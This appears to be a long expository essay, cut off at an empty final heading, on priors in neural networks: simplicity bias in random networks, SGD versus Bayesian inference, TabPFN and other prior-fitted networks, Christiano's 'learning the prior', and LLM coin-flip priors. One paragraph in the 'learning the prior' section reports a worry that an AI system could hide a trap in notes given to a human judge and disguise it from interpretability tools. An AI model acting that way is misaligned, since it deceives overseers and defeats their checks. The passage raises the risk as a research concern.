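A network trained from one seed among many usually can't consult the others, and Wei Dai's appeal to symmetry won't help it with a tumour, because it can't tell whether its seed made it too confident or too cautious. It can still make a correction if it has data on how much seeds typically matter. Suppose its developers have found that, over many questions, a quarter of the variation in log-odds comes from the seed and the rest from the questions, that both follow bell curves, and that the typical answer is even odds. A network that starts at a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9:1, should then estimate the average log-odds over all seeds as three-quarters of its own, which gives odds of 9^0.75, or about 5.2:1, and a probability of 0.84.

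Here the measured effect of seeds serves as Hanson's B, and it changes the network's answer. The robot had no such measurement, only a single coin toss and an account of how it got its prior. But the network will correct its first answer only if it treats that answer as a reading from a noisy instrument. Its developers would have to build or train it to do that, much as the designers of Demski's robot had to prepare it for cosmic rays.

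## Small networks before and after training: which functions they favour

Training runs that differ only in their random seed share a prior over functions. For a small enough network, we can work out this prior by hand.

A simple network has two inputs, switches A and B, and one weight for each. It adds up the weights of the switches that are on and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero and "no" otherwise. The developer draws both weights independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. With both switches off, the total is zero, so the output is always "no". Each of the other three settings can produce either output, so there are eight possible functions.

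Both weights are positive in a quarter of draws and negative in another quarter. In the rest, the weights have opposite signs, and the one with the larger magnitude determines the answer when both switches are on.

| Settings that get "yes" | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| A alone, B alone, both on | 1/4 |
| None | 1/4 |
| A alone, both on | 1/8 |
| B alone, both on | 1/8 |
| A alone | 1/8 |
| B alone | 1/8 |
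| Both on | 0 |
| A alone, B alone | 0 |

This table is the network's prior over functions. The developer may have had no opinion about switches, but her network gives each of the two most uniform functions twice the probability of each of four others, and it can't compute the last two at all. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, cite a proof that networks of this kind are equally likely to give any possible number of "yes" answers. Here, zero, one, two and three "yes" answers each have a probability of 1/4. Only one function outputs "yes" for every input, so that function has the full 1/4 probability.

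In general, let θ stand for all of a network's weights, f_θ for the function they compute, and p(θ) for the distribution of the initial weights. The prior probability of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket equals 1 if the weights compute f and 0 if they don't.

### Seven inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) estimated this prior for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units, and one yes-or-no output. Each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise (a ReLU unit). The seven inputs can be set in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and this network can compute almost all of them.

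The researchers drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. The fitted curve gives the most common function just over 1% of all draws, whereas if all functions had been equally likely, the researchers would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. The curve spans about 39 orders of magnitude in probability from the most common function to the rarest, but most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws are too few to show how rare the rarest functions are.

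The common functions were simple ones. The ideal measure of a function's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, but no algorithm can compute this in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead wrote out each function's 128 answers in a row and used a measure from the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods, which shorten a string by finding repeated patterns. A row of 128 noes is very simple by this measure, while the results of 128 coin tosses are usually complex. They compared the frequencies with a bound from information theory,

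P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound is only a ceiling, and a network that made all functions equally likely would also satisfy it. The evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from the sampling.

Other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. Switching the distribution of initial weights between bell-shaped and uniform, or changing its spread, had very little effect.

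### What training adds

Suppose the two-switch network now gets one training example, in which A alone should produce "yes". A Bayesian would discard the functions that say "no" and rescale the rest. If S is the training data and P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit it, then

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for each function that fits, and zero for the others. Three functions fit. The one that always says "yes" when any switch is on now has a probability of 1/2, and the other two have 1/4 each. The Bayesian probability of "yes" with both switches on is 3/4.

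In half of all draws, A's weight is already positive, so gradient descent has nothing to correct. In the other half, training raises A's weight in small steps until it is just above zero. B's weight stays the same because B was off in the example. If B's weight is negative, it will now almost always outweigh A's. As a result, only 5/8 of trained networks answer "yes" with both switches on, compared with 3/4 for the Bayesian. If training continues long after the first correct answer, A's weight can outgrow B's, and this share approaches 1.

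Mingard and colleagues measured how large such differences are in more realistic networks. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the error at each step from a small random batch of the data. They defined P_SGD(f | S) as the share of random starting points from which training reaches f if it stops as soon as the network makes no errors on S. In the main experiment, a network with two layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits using 10,000 images. Two trained networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) functions fit the training data.

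The researchers trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior. For the approximation they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches the Bayesian network exactly if the network's layers are infinitely wide. The same 913 functions appeared in both samples, accounting for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Bayesian posterior. A few tens of these functions made up 90% of the total in each case. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The researchers found similar agreement for pictures of clothes, film reviews and radar data.

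Their explanation is that training easily finds functions that occupy a large share of the possible weight settings, whatever route it takes. This explanation works only if the shares differ enormously between functions, and it doesn't require gradient descent to carry out Bayes' rule.

We shouldn't read too much into the agreement. A function's two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. That is very close when probabilities can differ by 30 orders of magnitude, but a developer who gives an event a 5% chance wouldn't say she agrees with a system that gives it 50%. The experiment also turned every output into a definite label, so it didn't test whether any network's stated confidence was right.

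Even a perfect match would hold only for all possible training runs taken together, so Mingard and colleagues see their result as a reason to use several networks to measure uncertainty.

### Where gradient descent and Bayes come apart

The largest gap appeared when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. With 50 test images, the functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the probability under gradient training. About three-quarters of trained networks computed functions that the Bayesian samples never produced, and they made more errors, 13.4% against 5.8%. Noisy labels spread the posterior over more functions, so the details of the training method have more influence on which function a network learns.

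Some training details affect the result but do not appear in Bayes' rule. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the batch from 32 images to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making the steps four times larger then lowered it to 2.14%. Neither change affects the prior or the training data, so the Bayesian posterior stays the same.

Mingard and colleagues also found that the two sets of probabilities matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 images to 20,000. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a similar dependence on training set size to explain two apparently conflicting findings. Some researchers had drawn random weights until a network fitted its training data, and found that such networks predicted badly. Others had used simulation methods from physics and concluded that most weight settings that fit the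 data predict well. The two groups had used training sets of different sizes. For networks with two-valued weights, Pakman and colleagues estimated how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew.

*Deep lifts* (2026) proves guarantees of good prediction for deep ReLU networks drawn uniformly from those that fit the data, even when some labels are wrong. This supports the view that architecture alone can explain much of a network's success. However, a randomly drawn network and a gradient-trained one could both predict well and still give different answers on individual cases.

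The Bayesian description therefore works least well when data are scarce or noisy, which is when a prior matters most.

### Turning down the preference for simplicity

In ReLU networks, the spread of the initial weights hardly changes the preference for simple functions. This made it hard to show that the preference was responsible for good predictions, since researchers couldn't weaken it and compare the results. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened it by using tanh units, which squeeze each weighted sum into the range from −1 to 1. If the initial weights are spread widely enough, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which a small change to an input can change the output a lot. The preference for simplicity weakens in this regime.

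One experiment compared initial weights with a spread of 1 and a spread of 8 in a ten-layer network with seven yes-or-no inputs. Each network learned a target function from 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and then predicted the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the unseen combinations. When the target was simple, the network with a spread of 8 made considerably more errors than the network with a spread of 1. It typically settled on functions more complex than the target, while the network with a spread of 1 most often settled on a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

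The network with a spread of 8 still favoured simplicity. The researchers estimated that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this preference was too weak to offset the growing number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If it falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 are together 2⁸ = 256 times as probable as functions of complexity 20, and a learner will keep finding complex functions that happen to fit.

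The team also predicted the results of training without using gradient descent. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how likely functions at that level were to fit the data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs gets m random training examples right with probability of about (1 − ε)^m, and the team averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level to get the estimate. For three target functions and both spreads of the initial weights, these predictions captured the main features of what a thousand training runs produced.

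This is better evidence for the Bayesian reading than a correlation, because the researchers changed the prior and the trained networks changed as predicted. They couldn't repeat the full calculation for larger image datasets, but a wider spread also led to worse predictions on those datasets. They also suggest that much of the progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that training adds to those at initialization. If so, a language model's prior over functions poorly predicts the probabilities the model will give.

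### Did the developers choose this prior?

None of these experiments measured what a developer expected the functions to be. The network's prior counts as hers only if her choice of architecture and initial weights is treated as a substitute for her beliefs. It is a weak substitute, because Valle Pérez and colleagues needed up to ten billion draws to find out what those choices implied for a network with seven inputs.

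The effect of the initial weights also depends on the type of unit. A change in their spread that hardly alters the prior of a ReLU network can ruin a tanh network's predictions on simple tasks.

Developers sometimes build a belief into the architecture. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over an image, which makes sense if an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling to such a network, so that it kept only the strongest response in each small area. The most accurate function it found became more probable, both in the Bayesian posterior and after gradient training, and the average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. A developer who adds max-pooling because she thinks small shifts don't matter moves the network's prior towards her own, but only for that one feature of images. The rest of the prior still comes from choices she made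 for other reasons.

Architectures also differ in how strongly they favour simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research in which Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, favour simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn from some noisy data that researchers can construct. It also mentions networks that favour complex functions because of specially designed units. A developer can therefore change this preference on purpose, but if she chose an architecture for other reasons, its preference may differ from her own.

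### Simple in which language?

Perhaps developers and networks still have similar priors because both prefer simple explanations. But a preference for simplicity doesn't settle which explanations are simple.

Suppose a machine has a light and three switches, A, B and C. The light is off when all the switches are off, on when only A is on, off when only B and C are on, and on when all three are on. Two rules fit these observations: the light is on when A is on, or it is on when an odd number of switches are on. If A and B are on but C is off, the first rule predicts that the light will be on, and the second predicts that it will be off.

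The developer describes rules in a language with the words A, B and C, and a symbol ⊕ that means "exactly one of these two is true". Her prior halves the probability of a rule for every extra symbol. The first rule, "A", has one symbol, and the second, "A ⊕ B ⊕ C", has five. If these are the only candidates, she favours the first by 16 to 1 and gives the light a 94% chance of being on.

A system may use another language, with no word for A but a word P for "an odd number of switches are on". In that language, the second rule is "P" and the first is "P ⊕ B ⊕ C". If the system also halves the probability for every extra symbol, it gives the light a 6% chance of being on. The two priors use the same formula for simplicity and are applied to the same data, and defining A in the second language takes as many symbols as defining P in the first.

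More data won't help if B and C are always both on or both off, because the two rules then make identical predictions, and the developer and the system stay at 94% and 6%. One observation in which B and C differ would show which rule is right.

The rule "an odd number of switches are on" may be simpler for people than for real networks. It is short in English, but flipping any switch changes the answer, and Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that the functions computed by random ReLU networks tend to be much less sensitive to such flips than functions chosen at random. The Lempel–Ziv measure depends on the order in which we list the inputs. In the usual order, "the first switch is on" gives 64 noes followed by 64 yeses. If we first list the settings with an even number of switches on, the odd-number rule gives that string instead.

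*Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues against the idea that networks approximate a universal preference for simplicity. Any predictor favours functions that are simple under some measure of description length, so saying only that a network favours simplicity isn't informative. This objection to calling the network's prior universal seems right. But the experiments show something more specific, because the researchers used standard measures of complexity that they hadn't built to fit the network, and functions that were simple by those measures also predicted real images well.

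The universal prior in question is Ray Solomonoff's. It gives a string of zeros and ones, b, the weight

λ_U(b) = sum of 2^(−length of program),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs that make a universal computer U print a string starting with b. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, and choosing U is like choosing a programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string that begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary language, "print zeros forever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones". In a "gruesome" language the second program is shorter, and a predictor that uses it may expect a one next.

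Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. A program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, so the weights the two priors give to any string can differ by at most a constant factor. A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that the priors' predictions almost surely converge as more of the string is observed, which is called merging. Merging can take a long time. A 1,000-bit translator allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes a thousand observations to overcome if each one only doubles the odds on the right answer.

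But no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior, and Neth shows that merging is no longer guaranteed for computable approximations to it. He uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that, for any computable predictor, one can build a string one digit at a time, always adding a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Each new digit at least halves the probability of the string so far, so the predictor gives the infinite string a probability of zero, even though a simple procedure generates it. Another computable predictor can give the same string a positive probability. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to this pair, because it requires the string to come from a source that both priors allow for, and the first predictor's prior rules this string out. According to a result by Nielsen and Stewart that Neth cites, at least one of the predictors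 must then give a positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

Neth thinks it plausible that any physical agent, human or artificial, can have only a computable prior. The theorem would then guarantee that a developer's and a network's predictions will merge only if the two already agreed about which patterns are possible. This requirement hardly matters with seven switches, because nothing is left to predict once they have seen all 128 settings, but with an endless stream of text there is always more to predict.

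## Networks trained to carry a prior that their developers wrote down

A network's architecture and initial weights give it a prior over functions, but nobody wrote that prior down. A developer who wants the network to use a particular prior can write a sampler, a program that generates imaginary datasets. She makes the kinds of data she considers more likely appear more often, then trains the network on the results. The sampler puts her prior in writing, so researchers can check the trained network's probabilities against it.

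### Learning from imaginary datasets

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method and called the resulting networks prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs. In each round of training, the sampler draws a task, such as a rule that links patients' measurements to their diagnoses. It generates a dataset from that task and hides some of the labels. The network receives the labeled examples and the inputs whose labels are hidden, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the network assigns to the hidden labels.

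The network's training data may include no real datasets. A user later puts a whole dataset and a new case into the network's input, and the network predicts the new case's label by in-context learning.

Suppose the sampler makes half its urns mostly red (two-thirds red balls) and half mostly blue (one-third red), and draws two balls from each, replacing the first before drawing the second. In 900 rounds, the first ball is red about 450 times, and the second is also red in about 250 of those. After a red first ball, the network minimizes its average loss by giving red a probability of 250/450, or 5/9, on the second draw. A Bayesian gets the same number. The red ball raises her probability that the urn is mostly red from 1/2 to 2/3, so her probability that the second ball is red is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

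The general proof is just as short. Let D be the labelled examples, x the new input and y its hidden label. Write p for the probabilities that follow from the sampler and q for the network's. The loss is

L = E[−log q(y | x, D)],

averaged over everything the sampler produces. Among all the rounds with the same D and x, the hidden labels occur with frequencies p(y | x, D), which are exactly the Bayesian's predictions after seeing D. Averaging over y first therefore gives

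L = E[KL(p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D))] + constant,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the constant doesn't depend on the network. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the network with the lowest possible loss makes the Bayesian's predictions. This assumes that some setting of the weights can produce those predictions. Training also has to find that setting, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

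The developer only needs to draw samples from the prior. She never has to calculate a posterior, or even the prior probability of a dataset, so she can use priors that are far too complicated for exact calculation.

Müller and colleagues tested a PFN's predictions against those of Gaussian processes with fixed settings, which can be calculated exactly. The PFN's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the remaining gap shrank as they trained it on more sampled datasets. When the settings were also uncertain, they had no exact formula, but the PFN still got closer to the right predictions than two standard approximations. It ran more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

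In *Universal priors* (2026), researchers trained a transformer on a prior with only two, five or ten possible distributions so that they could compute the exact Bayesian estimates. The transformer's distance from those estimates was very small compared with the excess error of the Bayesian estimates. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen distributions on which the Bayesian estimates did badly, which makes any distance look small. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that transformers could approximate Bayesian predictions in a range of settings, but had more trouble as the number of data dimensions and prior components increased.

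### A prior over spreadsheets

TabPFN, the best-known PFN, predicts a missing column in a table, such as which borrowers will default. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it on about 100 million synthetic tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). They generated the tables from structural causal models, in which each quantity is a function of its direct causes plus some noise.

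To make a table, the sampler first draws the table's size, number of columns and level of difficulty. It then draws a random graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and assigns a function to each arrow. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the starting points of the graph and passes them along the arrows, adding noise on the way. It picks some points at random as the visible columns and another as the label to predict, so the label can be a cause of some columns and an effect of others.

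Many details of the sampler express a belief about real tables:

| What the sampler does | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| Leaves parts of the graph unconnected | Columns that have nothing to do with the label |
| Uses decision trees for some arrows | Relationships that follow if-then rules |
| Rounds some numbers into buckets | Measurements that people record in bands |
| Blanks out some cells | Missing values |
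| Mixes some rows from a few prototypes | Rows that aren't independent of one another |

Hollmann and colleagues say they chose the ranges to cover the situations they expected to meet in real tables. This is unusually direct evidence of what developers believe, but they didn't write down the whole prior. Some arrows carry small neural networks with random weights, so the sampler's prior includes those networks' prior over functions. A developer can know every line of the program without knowing how often it makes, say, the second column a good predictor of the label.

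She may also disagree with the network about a table even when it computes the posterior correctly, because working out what the sampler she wrote implies for 5,000 rows takes far more calculation than she can do in her head. If she trusts the sampler, she should adopt the network's number, but if that number seems absurd, she has learned that the sampler doesn't express the prior she intended.

The researchers tested TabPFN and other methods on 29 real classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They measured how well each method ranked cases, then rescaled the results so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 with its default settings. CatBoost, the strongest rival at default settings, averaged 0.752, and it reached 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning, while TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds. This test doesn't show whether TabPFN's probabilities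 were right, because a model that gives every borrower half the right chance of default would still rank them perfectly.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) includes a better test for that purpose, ScoringBench, which grades whole predicted distributions with proper scoring rules. Under these rules, a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probabilities she actually holds. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first of 52 methods on ScoringBench and first of 89 on TabArena, the main benchmark for tables. It accepts up to a million rows, compared with a thousand for the first TabPFN. Two months later, Kong (2026) claimed in *Mitra-v2* that an Amazon network led all single models on TabArena after its developers widened their mix of synthetic data. In both papers, the company is reporting on its own product.

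### Who corrects whom?

The TabPFN sampler has changed between versions, partly because of how earlier networks performed. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested networks of this kind on harder tables. According to Prior Labs, even the best of them fell behind tuned conventional methods when the test rows came from a later time or from a new group, such as an unfamiliar hospital. They also did worse on tables with very many rows or columns. Prior Labs then adjusted its sampler to produce more realistic grouped tables, more tables with many columns, and more columns with many categories. The company closed much of the gap, but tuned conventional networks still do best in that benchmark on new groups, later times and very large tables. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of those networks for new groups and later times.

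The developers corrected the sampler after seeing benchmark results, so it no longer reflects what they believed before they had seen any. This is acceptable because a prior only has to come before the evidence in the current table, and people also learn from past tables. But any match between the network and its developers may come partly from the developers changing their minds in response to the benchmarks.

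It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the prior. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that the second version of TabPFN changed the sampler and the architecture together, so nobody can credit its gains to the prior alone. TabPFN-3.5 also changed both.

Some developers use real tables instead. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites one network that performed competitively after large-scale training on real datasets, and another study that improved the second version of TabPFN by training it further on real tables, so the sampler had evidently missed something about them. But a developer who adds such training gives up the written prior, because no program generates all of the network's training data any more.

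### When the table isn't one the sampler would make

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on another group of these networks, states the main limit, which is that a network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior. This limit covers two different failures, which can be distinguished using the urns.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that an urn contains only red balls, but she forgets to put such urns in the sampler. Before any draw, she gives red a probability of 50.5% and the network gives it 50%. Then ten red balls come out in a row. Training included many such runs, because the sampler produces one in roughly every 115 rounds of this length. The network gives the next ball a 67% chance of being red, which reflects near certainty that the urn is mostly red. The developer gives it an 85% chance, because she now thinks the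 urn is more likely than not to be all red. The network learned the sampler's prior correctly, but that prior differs from hers, and the first predictions barely showed the difference.

After a hundred red balls in a row, Bayes' rule still gives 67% under the sampler. But the sampler would produce such a run only about once in 10¹⁸ tries, so training almost certainly never included one, and the loss would hardly change however badly the network handled it. On such a run, the network may not follow the prior that its developer wrote. TabPFN was trained on 100 million tables, so a kind of table that a sampler makes once in a billion tries has only about a 10% chance of appearing among them.

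It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred because the exact posterior is unknown for a prior as complicated as TabPFN's. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch between synthetic tables and real lending data can reduce both accuracy and calibration, and treats the transfer to lending as something to test. The network's uncertainty estimates offer little protection against this mismatch because, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, they depend on the same sampler. In medicine, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage for the newer networks over conventional methods.

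Developers can widen the sampler, but only after they realise what is missing. *TabICLv2* describes a version of TabPFN whose sampler lets causal relationships drift over time, which expresses the belief that next year's patients may differ from this year's.

### Priors over languages

A PFN keeps its weights fixed when it processes a new dataset. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) instead puts the prior into the weights from which a network starts learning. McCoy and Griffiths began with a Bayesian model that favours certain kinds of formal language. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's".

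The method uses meta-learning, or training a network to learn well. A program draws a language from the Bayesian prior, trains the network briefly on a few of its strings, and measures how well the network predicts other strings from that language. It then adjusts the network's starting weights so that the same brief training would have worked better. After many languages, the starting weights suit the languages that are likely under the prior. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) describes the network as a two-layer LSTM (a design that reads text one symbol at a time) with 1,024 units per layer. To learn a new language from ten examples, the network makes only six passes through them.

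The resulting network could learn formal languages from a few examples, as the Bayesian model can. It could also learn parts of English syntax from ordinary text, which is too complex for the Bayesian model to handle in practice. It did better than a standard network on recursion, where a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind, and on priming, where one sentence makes a similar structure more likely in the next. English wasn't among the sampled languages, so the network applied what it had learned to something the prior didn't describe.

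Better learning doesn't prove that the network copied the prior, though. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms Rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) reports that meta-training on a single well-chosen formal language can help as much as meta-training on 5,000. It attributes this to the network acquiring useful mechanisms, such as a way to count. A network that can count will learn "equal numbers of a's and b's" quickly, whatever probability the developers' prior gave that language. To show that the priors match, researchers would have to compare the network's probabilities with the Bayesian model's, as Müller and colleagues did for Gaussian processes.

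### Copying an ideal Bayesian's answers

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied a related idea to models already trained on ordinary text. The models had to recommend flights to simulated travellers, whose tastes they could infer only from earlier choices. Without special training, they performed far worse than an ideal Bayesian. The researchers then trained them to imitate the recommendations of a Bayesian program that assigned a probability to every possible set of tastes and updated these probabilities after each choice.

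The Bayesian program's early recommendations were often wrong, but they could still be better to learn from than correct ones. Suppose half of all travellers care mainly about price and half about speed. The price-minded choose a cheap, slow flight nine times in ten, and the others choose it two times in ten. After one such choice, the chance that the traveller is price-minded is 0.9/1.1, or 82%, so the program recommends another cheap flight. If this traveller actually prefers speed, a teacher who knew that would recommend a fast flight, and a model that learned from this teacher would be rewarded for an answer that the evidence didn't support.

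The improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping, which the models hadn't trained on. Whether they acquired the Bayesian's prior is less clear, because they learned from recommendations, and a model that gives "price-minded" a 51% chance recommends the same flight as one that gives it 82%. The method therefore teaches a model to respond to evidence without determining the probabilities it reports. The ideal Bayesian also had an advantage, because the researchers had invented the travellers and could list every possible set of tastes in advance.

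### What if nobody can write the sampler?

A developer may have well-founded opinions about whether a bill will pass but be unable to write a program that generates realistic parliaments. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the priors implicit in neural networks are wrong from our point of view, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways we don't endorse. He thinks these problems may hinder systems meant to help people more than systems with simple goals, including harmful ones, because systems meant to help may more often need answers to the questions on which a network's prior does worst.

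His companion essay, *Learning the prior* (2020), proposes using people's judgements in place of a sampler. Let Z be a body of notes that a person can read, containing background facts, rules of thumb and explanations. Given training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a program searches for the notes

Z* = the Z that maximises log P_H(Z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z).

Here P_H(Z) is how plausible a human judge finds the notes before considering the examples, and P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z) is the probability she would give to the right label if she assumed the notes were true. The judge then uses Z* to make predictions about new cases, and a network learns to imitate those predictions so that she doesn't have to make all of them herself. The network never has to use its own prior to extrapolate from the original examples.

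In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, the hospital has put a marker on the scans of its sickest patients. With one set of notes, which describes what tumours look like, the right diagnosis gets a geometric mean probability of 0.90 per scan. With a second set, which describes the marker as a sign of a tumour, it gets 0.91. The examples favour the second set by (0.91/0.90)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63,000 to 1. If the judge finds the claim about markers a million times less plausible, the first set is favoured overall by about 16 to 1, and it will also work at a hospital that doesn't use markers. A network trained directly on the scans might have relied on the marker. A third set of notes could do better than either by describing the tumours and also explaining why the marker predicts them at this hospital and nowhere else.

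This is the right kind of method for giving a system its developers' prior, because the developers state their probabilities and nobody has to infer them from an architecture. One serious problem is that useful notes about medicine or politics might be too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggests that another network could stand in for the notes and answer questions about them, while AI assistants help the judge to assess it. But then the judge's P_H(Z) would depend on systems that have priors of their own.

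The search could also find false notes that persuade her. A commenter on the proposal worried that an AI system trying to control the final predictions could hide a trap in the notes. Interpretability tools, which examine a network's inner workings, might expose the trap, but the system would have a strong incentive to make the notes look safe to those tools as well. This objection becomes more serious as the range of notes the program can search grows.

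Choosing only the best notes discards uncertainty, even with an honest search. If two explanations have odds of 16 to 1, a Bayesian keeps a 6% chance for the second, while a judge who takes the winning notes as true drops it. The notes could describe this uncertainty, but the search has to score them higher when they do. The judge must also set aside what she already knows about the examples. A radiologist who formed her opinions from the same X-rays would count them twice, once in P_H(Z) and again in the sum.

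*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains a simplified version and says it has enough serious open questions to be "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". The published follow-ups have mostly been essays too. *notes on learning the prior* analyses problems raised by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, and values the idea as an instructive exercise but not as a complete plan. One condition for safety suggested in the discussion there is that developers can restrict a system to acting only on the human-readable notes. That would require a reliable way to find out what else the system knows, which is an unsolved problem.

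## Language models shown coin flips

Developers don't write a sampler for the text a language model learns from, so researchers have to measure the model's prior. Coin flips make this fairly easy. If all the flips come from one coin with a fixed chance of heads, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer after any number of flips, which researchers can compare with the model's answer.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They used small models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, that anyone can download: Gemma 2, Phi-2, Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMoE. They tested most of them both with and without instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

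### The probability of heads before any flips

The researchers gave each model 50 unfinished sentences, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and read off the probabilities it gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. When a model split "tails" into two tokens, they multiplied the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first. They then rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to add up to one. For example, if "heads" gets 0.35 and "tails" gets 0.15, with the rest going to other words, the rescaled probability of heads is 0.70.

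Every model favoured heads, some of them strongly. The researchers then told the models how the coin behaved, with sentences like "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." The models without instruction tuning mostly kept giving heads roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was close to 0% or 100%. Size made little difference across the Pythia models tested, which ranged from 70 million to 12 billion weights.

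It isn't clear that the 70% reflects a belief about coins. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration about text, and writers may mention heads more often than coins land on it. Gupta and colleagues think some models split "tails" into several tokens because the word was too rare in their data to get its own. The frequency of words in text is a weaker explanation for why the models ignore the stated bias, since a writer who has just said that his coin rarely lands on heads will usually report tails.

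Researchers often can't read token probabilities from closed models, so they ask for a flip many times and count the answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a fair flip 200 times and got heads in 85% of its replies. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1".

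Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, one of them a coin with a 70% chance of heads. They made 1,000 separate requests for each distribution, and ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15.

These results show that the models are bad at producing random answers, which is different from having a wrong prior. Someone who always says "heads" when asked to imagine a flip may still refuse to bet on heads at worse than even odds. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could accurately describe the same distributions that it couldn't sample from. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model asked to write down a prior for a coin it knew nothing about gave a uniform distribution over the coin's bias, which implies a 50% probability of heads on a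 single flip. The prior a study finds therefore depends heavily on how it is measured, and other researchers used yet another method to elicit GPT-4's prior for coins.

Post-training seems to make the sampling problem worse. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the token probabilities. The pretrained version of OLMo 3 gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

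### Updating on the flips

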